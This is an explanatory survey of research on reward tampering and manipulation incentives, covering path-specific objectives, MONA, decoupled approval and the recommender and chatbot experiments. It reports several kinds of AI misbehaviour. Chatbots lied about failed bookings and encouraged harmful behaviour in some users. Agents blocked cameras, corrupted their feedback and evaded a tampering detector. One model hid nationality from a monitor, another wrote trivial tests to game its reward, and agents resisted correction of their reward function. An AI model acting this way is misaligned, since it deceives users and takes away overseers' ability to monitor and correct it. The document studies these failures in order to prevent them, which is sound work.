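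Their clickbait example shows that shortening the horizon can remove one incentive but create another. A misleading headline wins the next click but loses the user's trust in the site, so only a short-sighted system would use it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons.

Making a system short-sighted can also be hard. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

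Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The learners now often cooperated, even though the reward for each step had not changed. One explanation is that learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting higher rewards when selection took place, so selection favoured foresight that their own training did not reward.

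Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that invests in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner there, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen with ordinary training, although small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

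They then simulated a news recommender with several types of users. People who like what they see visit more often, and everyone becomes more interested in the topics shown to them. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The added change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Context swapping did not work in this environment.

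### The path-specific recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the same simulation, with ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 parallel environments. They ran each method with 100 random seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps. The networks learned by gradient descent to predict users' clicks. The researchers used the path-specific objective in the selection score because selection rewards recommenders that have made their users predictable.

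That score needs a value for what users' preferences would have been without the recommender's influence. The fixed-state version used their preferences at the start of the run. The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

All three versions reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty to the platform, which Farquhar and colleagues had chosen not to protect, changed about as much as before. This suggests that the objective removed the incentive they targeted rather than just making the recommender less effective.

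Context swapping looked better at first, because changing environments at every step slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift. Farquhar and colleagues see it as an imperfect policy baseline. Each learner eventually returns to environments it has already influenced, so the incentive is weaker but still there. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the situation in which each decision is made.

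Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objectives. They drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. The experiment therefore measures how much of the drift comes from selection for influence, in a simulation where much of it has other causes. It doesn't show whether the remaining drift is harmful, because it measures only how far preferences have moved from where they began, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know what desirable behaviour would look like here.

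The test was also easy in that the experimenters had written the rules by which users' preferences change, so they could calculate what those preferences would otherwise have been. A company would have to estimate the rules from its records.

### Estimating how a recommender changes people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do so before a new recommender goes live. They start from records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. Preferences do not appear in such records, so the method assumes a known rule linking preferences to choices, under which people are more likely to pick items that suit them. It then works as follows:

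1. Train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from their history, so that the assumed rule reproduces the choice they made.
2. Draw a list from the new recommender, and use the inferred preferences to simulate the user's choice from it.
3. Add that simulated choice to the history, and repeat for as many steps as required.

The output is a forecast of how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet. Carroll and colleagues judge the forecast by comparing it with "safe" preferences. They use two stand-ins for these, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

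Let E be the engagement that a recommender's items earn under the user's actual preferences, E₀ what the same items would earn under the initial preferences, and Eₙ what they would earn under the natural ones. The distance from safe preferences is E − E₀ in one case and E − Eₙ in the other. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives

E − (E − E₀)/3 − (E − Eₙ)/3 = (E + E₀ + Eₙ)/3,

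which is, apart from the constant factor, the objective they trained on. Subtracting half of each distance would cancel E and leave only hypothetical engagement. A penalty on changing people and a reward for hypothetical clicks are therefore closely related here. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides, list the method under both headings. Even with E removed, some incentive would remain. Users choose items with their actual preferences, so a recommender could still gain by steering them towards items that their safe preferences would rate highly.

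The simulated users' preferences followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the first test, the recommenders trained on these users directly.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
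| Long-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, combined objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, combined objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender trained only on engagement got the most engagement, but with items that its users would not have valued under either their initial or their natural preferences. The combined objective reversed this, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a much larger loss than Farquhar and colleagues found. The two simulations differ too much to compare directly, but neither supports a general claim that removing the incentive sacrifices little performance.

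A second test trained recommenders on the learned user model instead of on the simulated users themselves. The model had been trained on 7,500 interaction records, each only ten steps long. The recommenders did almost as well when tested on the simulated users. Those trained on the combined objective scored 15.52 in total, compared with 3.36 for those trained on engagement alone.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the recommenders. It estimated the engagement-only recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and estimated that users with natural preferences would have got 1.48 from that recommender's items, when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so an auditor could have used it to choose the safer one, but would have badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

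These results depend on a favourable set-up. All the simulated users began with similar preferences, and Carroll and colleagues chose an environment that would reward manipulation. The method still worked when its rule for how people choose was somewhat wrong, but they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways and to require more varied data. The results also depend on which preferences are treated as safe. In their 2024 comparison, Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter objective that forbids any departure from the preferences people would have developed without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

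### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots learn from people's approval much as recommenders learn from clicks. Carroll and colleagues (2024) liken the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings to judging an outcome by the preferences a person ends up with. Under that standard, any reward a system gains by changing someone's preferences counts in full. In the conspiracy example, this makes manipulating Bob the best policy even when there is only one step.

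In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a trip but the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

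Williams and colleagues varied the share of users in therapy-like conversations who would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour. When the share was only 2%, the model learned to identify those users from information it had about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

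The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the settings is unrealistic. They cite a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of them path-specific. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in several settings. In the booking task, though, this stopped the model from lying but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues mention Farquhar and colleagues' proposal but doubt that any existing approach is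 sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

How well a path-specific objective would work depends on what produces the thumbs-up in each setting. Suppose the designers calculate the reward as if the user's opinions and desires had kept their original values.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why the user approves | Would it still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage harmful behaviour | The user already wanted encouragement | Yes |
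| Politics | Agree with extreme views | The user already held them | Yes |
| Advice on a risky choice | Leave out the dangers | The user takes the risk, enjoys it and rates later messages higher | Yes, unless the user's decision also counts as delicate |
| Booking | Lie about a failed booking | The user believes that they have a ticket | Yes, unless beliefs about the booking also count as delicate |

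The last column is based on reasoning, not experiment. In the therapy and politics settings, the model wins people's approval by exploiting what they already want or believe, without having to change it. An objective that ignores changes of opinion would therefore still reward the model for that approval. This problem differs from the recommender's, though both look like manipulation from the outside.

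Optimizing only one step ahead would not help in those two settings either, because each exchange is a single reply followed by a rating. MONA, which rewards each step by its immediate result and an overseer's approval, could help if the overseer's judgment replaced the user's rating. If the thumbs-up still counted as the immediate reward, the model would keep an incentive to flatter.

In the booking setting, a path-specific objective could remove the reward for lying if the designers also treated the user's beliefs about the booking as delicate. They would need to choose the baseline carefully. If the calculation assumed that the user had heard nothing, a successful booking might earn no more than a failed one, much as truthful signals earned nothing in the betting game of Sahbane and colleagues. If it assumed that the user had received an accurate report, the rating would depend on whether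 the chatbot had really made the booking, so neither lying about a failure nor admitting it would earn anything.

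## Do they keep an agent from influencing its own reward?

The chatbot that lied about a booking earned its thumbs-up by changing what a person believed. An agent can also act on the program that computes its reward, the sensors that feed the program, or the data that trains it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it. A robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin exploits the rule if it tips the bin out and starts again, but tampers if it edits the counter. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run any code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could set its own score from inside the game.

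### The reward function as a node

The usual model of reinforcement learning treats the reward function as fixed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make it a variable with its own place in the diagram:

- action → next state → reward
- action → next reward function → reward
- user's intentions → next reward function

The designers want the agent to earn reward through the state. The path through the reward function also meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so the diagram allows for an incentive to tamper with that function. If a person scores the agent's work, their judgement replaces the reward function, and the path runs from the action through the judgement to the reward.

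Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The user wants diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The program mistakenly starts with the signs reversed. The user corrects both numbers if the agent passes by, but the agent can flip either number itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent with enough skill sets both to 1 and collects everything.

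### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let S_t be the state at step t and F_t the reward function in place at that step. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_t) over the later steps, so it gains if F_t changes to give higher rewards. Under the remedy, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_k) instead, so later changes to the function do not affect how those states are scored. Farquhar and colleagues, in their paper on path-specific objectives, classify this as a fixed-state baseline, with the reward function as the delicate state.

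A longer path survives. Tomorrow the agent will obey whatever reward function is then in place, so it can influence its own later behaviour through the function:

action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward, as scored by function 1.

An agent that takes this into account gathers rocks, leaves the special squares alone, and stays away from the user. It avoids the user because today's function rewards rocks, and after a correction it would gather diamonds for the rest of the run. Everitt and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have over its reward function is to preserve it. This incentive helps if the danger is accidental damage to the function, but it hurts if the function is wrong and somebody needs to fix it.

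Another version of the agent plans as though today's function would also govern all its later actions. Its calculation leaves out the arrow from function 2 to action 2, so it has no reason to resist correction. In the example, this agent does not avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so the mistake could persist if its route did not pass the user. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two versions, but only this one matches their objective, which uses the filled-in state everywhere the state matters, including in the agent's later decisions.

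Both versions also assume that the reward function influences nothing except the agent. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The general path-specific objective does not need this assumption, because it also fills in the function where other people respond to it.

### Learning what the reward should be

Agents often learn their reward function from people while already acting on what they have learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer determines the child's reward function, and the banker's function gives a reward of 10 while the doctor's gives 1.

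Suppose the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor. The child then chooses a reward function by choosing a parent, and does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Now suppose that the parents always agree, and that banker and doctor are equally likely. Asking either parent reveals something that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. Formally, let h be everything the agent has done and seen, and let μ range over the possible worlds. A process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each reward function R can be written as

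P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over μ.

The agent's history appears only in the last term, as evidence about which world the agent is in. The agent's actions cannot change which reward function goes with that world.

An agent can also influence a process without changing the odds. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. In a chess example, an agent exploits this kind of influence. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if its side loses. White and black remain equally likely to be the colour whose victory earns it reward, but the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

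Armstrong and colleagues give a remedy, called a policy baseline, that works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. Suppose the reward is written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago cannot influence it, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but this does not change the reward.

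They tested the remedy on a four-by-three grid with money north of the agent and a stethoscope south of it. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Until an ordinary agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the reward functions for the two careers.

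| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by the correct function | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because the money is worth the full 10 only if the agent hears the answer. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under both the banker's function and the doctor's. In the second row, the agent avoids hearing an answer it could also predict, because half of the banker's reward is more than all of the doctor's.

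Everitt and colleagues analyse the same remedy under the name counterfactual reward function. In the rocks and diamonds example, the default policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it gathers diamonds without waiting for the correction. It still has an incentive to learn more about what the function would have been, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. An agent that instead uses today's function obeys corrections after they happen but does not plan for them.

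Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the remedies, so that the agent learns its reward function in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though the learning process would never change. Users could then replace the process if it went wrong, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

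These remedies protect the reward function but not the information it receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the reward function, though unaltered, rewards it for them. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which it needs for planning, instead of from what the camera shows. An agent that remembers taping up a picture will not believe it has found a diamond. This would work only if the designers could interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent gained nothing by changing the model that produces them.

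### Approval for an action the agent did not take

When a person supplies the feedback, designers can separate the action that might corrupt the feedback from the action that the feedback evaluates. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval reflects the long-term consequences of the queried action, so the agent needs to optimize only one step ahead.

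Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval the system records. If the feedback is about the action taken, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. Now suppose the agent presses the button half the time, and the action that receives feedback is drawn separately from the action taken. The recorded approval then averages 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing the button. Pressing the button inflates both averages equally, so training still favours work.

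The proof generalises this. Let δ be the approval that the queried action k deserves, c the amount that the action taken adds to the record, and g(k) the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. The expected training update is

E[(δ + c) × g(k)] = E[δ × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last term separates because the two actions are drawn independently, and it is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. So the update is, on average, the same as it would be with honest feedback.

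Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. A baseline that changes with the agent's policy normally undermines the proofs that training converges. That is not a problem here, because the corruption adds the same amount to every answer and so cannot change which one is highest.

Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings. An action might raise approval only for queries about itself, for instance by persuading the supervisor that it was a good idea. Suppose the button adds its 10 only when the query is also about the button. If the agent presses it half the time, the average recorded approval is 5 for the button and 1 for work, so training favours the button. If the agent presses it less than one time in ten, the button's average is below 1 and training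 still favours work. They suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if the agent rarely tries them.

They tested it in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The system stores feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so an agent can corrupt it by pushing or throwing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The supervisor was a separate network that had learned the task from true rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

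| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident, and decoupled approval matched that rate. Much of the improvement comes from looking only one step ahead, since agents that received approval for the action they took tampered when a block lay in their way but did not seek one out. The pattern was the same with a second learning algorithm, where decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%.

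The tampering detector, a network trained on labelled examples, caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment gave the decoupled agents a supervisor that already knew how valuable each action was. Human supervisors would find the job harder, because they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

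### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

MONA also trains the agent one step at a time, on the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by influencing the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the recommender trained on clicks predicted by a frozen user model as a special case of MONA with the environment's own reward removed. MONA can also be read as a path-specific objective, though they do not describe it that way. If every later state counts as delicate, all later rewards take the values they would have had under the default action, so an action's path-specific score is its immediate reward plus a constant. MONA adds approval to that score to restore some of the foresight lost by holding later rewards fixed.

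**Writing tests and code.** In the first test environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which the system scores by whether it passes those tests. Another model checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.1, and the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then gives thorough tests a total reward of 0.7 and trivial ones 1.1, while MONA gives both 0.1.

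With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests. Nothing in its reward favoured thorough tests over trivial ones, so the quality of its tests probably depended on habits it had before training.

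**Loan decisions.** In the loan test mentioned earlier, a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary, and the model decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it learned to pass on nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA model scored about 0.4.

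To check that nationality caused the decisions, they swapped it in each application and kept everything else the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. Such a swap usually measures only the direct effect of a sensitive attribute, but nationality influences nothing else in these invented applications, so the swap measures the whole effect. But MONA did not make the reward fairer. If the model had been able to see nationality when it made the decision, using it would have raised its immediate reward, and MONA would have encouraged that.

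**Blocking a camera.** In the third environment, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can earn the reward twice, which is a form of tampering with the reward's input. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

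In further experiments on the grid, lengthening the agent's horizon made cheating more common. MONA also retrained an agent that started out always cheating, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

### Where the approval comes from

The approval in the camera test came from a policy that already did the task properly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would collect. But the theorem is about the reward as written, so if that reward is given for blocking the camera, approval that meets this condition will also be high for blocking it. They also prove that approval based on an expert's expected reward produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert.

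They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on what the agent's actions achieve. In the safest, an overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. In the next, which they expect to suit most cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. A prediction market could forecast better, but traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and lead the overseer to approve the summary. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and passes the resulting reward back to the earlier step, which is ordinary training.

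Heath tried to replace the ideal overseer in the camera test with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it would lead to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, as the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe. Training the second classifier also requires recognised examples of cheating, but MONA is meant to help when nobody can recognise them.

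### What one-step exploits and long steps leave open

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. In conversation, it could tell people what they want to hear, as the chatbots in the therapy and politics settings did. Farquhar and colleagues think that people can detect such exploits more easily than plans spread over many steps, and they advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If one action is an instruction such as "increase this month's sales", the step includes everything done to carry it out, including any tampering. Uesato and colleagues raise the same worry about high-level actions that set off long sequences of smaller ones.

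Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies do not settle how to specify a good reward function. An agent that never influences its reward function will still pursue whatever that function rewards.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears. A MONA agent can carry out the first half of an exploit by accident because that half looks good by itself, and a language model may start training with habits that the training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental exploit much less dangerous than one that training has optimised for.

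MONA's restriction to plans that an overseer can foresee also rules out some useful discoveries. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. Developers could still notice most exploits and correct the reward, and the researchers advised improving monitoring first. They warned against using the monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, since a capable agent may learn to evade the monitor, as the agent trained against the tampering detector did. They expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once models could copy themselves or stop their developers from correcting them.

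## What harm can remain once the incentive is gone?

An agent can still influence something after the reward for doing so is removed. In the earlier example, the recommender gets 3 + P + 2O clicks, where P is 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and the user's opinion O takes the same value as P. A path-specific objective with apolitical posts as the default scores posts with O held at 0, but political posts still score higher, by 4 to 3. The recommender therefore shows the same posts as it would with ordinary training, and the user's opinion changes just as much.

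Farquhar and colleagues call this an incentivised side effect. They give the example of a user who, given their present view of the world, would be most interested in content that would radicalise them. The same kind of side effect occurred in their recommender experiment, because an accurate recommender showed users one topic more often, which made their preferences drift faster.

### Stability

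A path-specific objective therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which is both manipulable and stable. The box comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots, but it stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" draws a parallel with computer security, where a safe system withstands ordinary use and a secure one withstands an attacker. If a program makes its user type out a full command before deleting their files, accidental deletion becomes unlikely, but an attacker can type the command too. A secret password would prevent both accidental and malicious deletion. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are safe in this sense but not secure.

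To show that a state is unstable, it is enough to find one natural behaviour that has bad results even though it was adopted for other reasons. Proving stability is much harder. If a state is manipulable, some actions harm it, and an agent might take them for an unrelated purpose, so no manipulable state can be stable under every possible behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree and has to be established by observation.

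They think this assumption is reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the computer that holds a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. They put people's political preferences in the second group, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. That example is less convincing for a recommender, which chooses which of those pressures reach a person. A recommender also searches systematically for whatever gets clicks, so if the posts that get clicks are also the ones that shift opinions, it will keep shifting opinions without aiming to.

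Path-specific objectives generalise earlier proposals such as frozen user models and decoupled approval. Those proposals also need stability, though Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody had acknowledged this.

### A sword and a mace

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised the more troubling possibility that an agent can still benefit from the forbidden influence through another variable. They criticized the recommender that Carey and colleagues had proposed, which is rewarded for the clicks users would have given with their original opinions.

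One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. Its software picks each new player's first opponent. If it picks a stronger player with an expensive weapon, the newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To keep the software from being rewarded for changing how players rank the weapons, the designers calculate its reward as though each player still had their original ranking.

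In the first version, the shop sells a longsword and a flashier sword that costs more but is no better in play. The player knows this at the start. Losing to the flashy sword makes them overrate it. Losing to either sword also teaches them something about the game, namely that swords are useful, and this lesson is the same in both cases. With the ranking held at its original value, the software predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they meet. It gains nothing by choosing the flashy one, and the objective works. (The two choices tie, so nothing stops the software from choosing the flashy sword either.)

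In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so someone who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Changed, prefers the mace | 20 |
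| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed |

The objective depends on the missing entry, but every player who meets the mace changes in both skills and ranking. In one model that fits the first two rows, ranking determines what players buy, which gives 5 for the missing entry. In another, skills determine it, which gives 20. A million more players would only add copies of the first two rows, so both models would still fit perfectly. If the software has learned the second model, it keeps matching newcomers with mace-wielders just as it did before the designers intervened.

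The two versions differ in mutual information, which two variables share when knowing one helps to predict the other. In the first version, knowing what the player learned about swords doesn't help to predict their ranking. In the second, it is enough to work out the ranking completely, so it can be used in place of the ranking. Armstrong and Gorman expect something similar in most realistic cases. Outcomes typical of a manipulative action are also typical of high spending, so a learner that looks for patterns will connect them.

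In real data, a few players would meet the mace and keep their original ranking, but those players are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on that one artist's taste.

The problem does not arise if the variable held fixed is a random future event that the agent's present choices do not affect, a case Armstrong had studied earlier. Unlike opinions and rankings, such an event shares no information with anything the agent does now.

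### Is that only a side effect?

The researchers who introduced control incentives agreed that an agent may still influence a variable it has no control incentive over, especially when that variable is statistically tied to the reward. They replied that the concept was meant to capture only what the agent would influence as a means to reward, not everything it influences. Everitt and colleagues therefore renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in 2021, keeping the definition essentially the same.

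Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than the phrase "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports this. A recommender that shows political posts because they are interesting would be rewarded even if the posts changed no one's opinion. But if players buy maces only because their ranking has changed, all of the extra 15 comes from the manipulation, even though the software attributes it to the players' skills.

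This is consistent with the theorem that a path-specific objective removes the incentive. The theorem assumes that the calculation uses the true function for purchases, and here the software has learned a false one. Designers can therefore draw the right diagram, cut the right arrows, and still train the behaviour they meant to prevent.

Koen Holtman found it unclear whether the problem in the example was changing rankings or maximising purchases at all, and drew the diagram differently. In Holtman's version, skills and rankings are separate variables joined by an arrow, and another arrow runs directly from the choice of opponent to purchases. The direct arrow covers any other effect of that choice on purchases, such as when an opponent who is sure to win steals all the player's possessions and the player has to buy replacements. Designers worried about the mace can then hold both the player's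 skills and ranking at their original values, so that skills can't act as a stand-in.

With both held fixed, the mace and the longsword score the same in the example, so the remedy works. It also removes any reward for matches that teach the player something useful. Holtman observes that the designers could keep finding and fixing more channels, and that each step would make the software less able to raise purchases. In practice it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

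### Measuring influence without asking about motive

Carey defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, for influence that may or may not serve the agent's goal. The designers choose a baseline policy π′, a way δ of measuring the distance between two values of a variable W, and a threshold c above zero. There is an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c.

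Suppose clicks are 3 + P, so that opinions do not affect them, and the baseline shows apolitical posts. The only optimal policy shows political posts, which moves the user's opinion from 0 to 1. There is an impact incentive on the opinion for any threshold below 1, but no instrumental control incentive. If the baseline also showed political posts, the distance between the opinions under the policy and the baseline would be 0, and there would be no impact incentive. A company that compared its recommender with last year's equally polarising one would therefore find no impact incentive.

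A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to that variable and from the decision to a utility node. The variable need not lie between the two. The proof is short:

1. If the decision cannot affect the variable, the variable takes the same value under every policy, so the distance is 0.
2. If the decision cannot affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is 0.
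3. If the decision can affect both, take a model in which the variable and the utility simply copy a decision of 0 or 1. Any optimal policy chooses 1. A baseline that chooses 0 then gives the variable a different value.

A path-specific objective removes the link from opinions to reward, but the posts still affect both opinions and the hypothetical clicks. However the reward is redesigned, the diagram alone therefore cannot rule out an impact incentive unless the agent's choices stop affecting its reward altogether, in which case training has nothing to improve.

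### Penalising the change itself

If the influence itself is the problem, whether or not the agent has an incentive for it, designers can add an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline value. The next table compares this remedy with the path-specific objective for a user whose opinion O equals P. The path-specific objective uses apolitical posts as its default, and the impact measure subtracts 4 if the opinion moves from 0 to 1. Apolitical posts score 3 throughout, so the recommender shows political posts wherever they score above 3.

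| Clicks | Political posts, ordinary reward | Political posts, path-specific | Political posts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − P + 2O | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 + P + 2O | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 + P | 4 | 4 | 0 |

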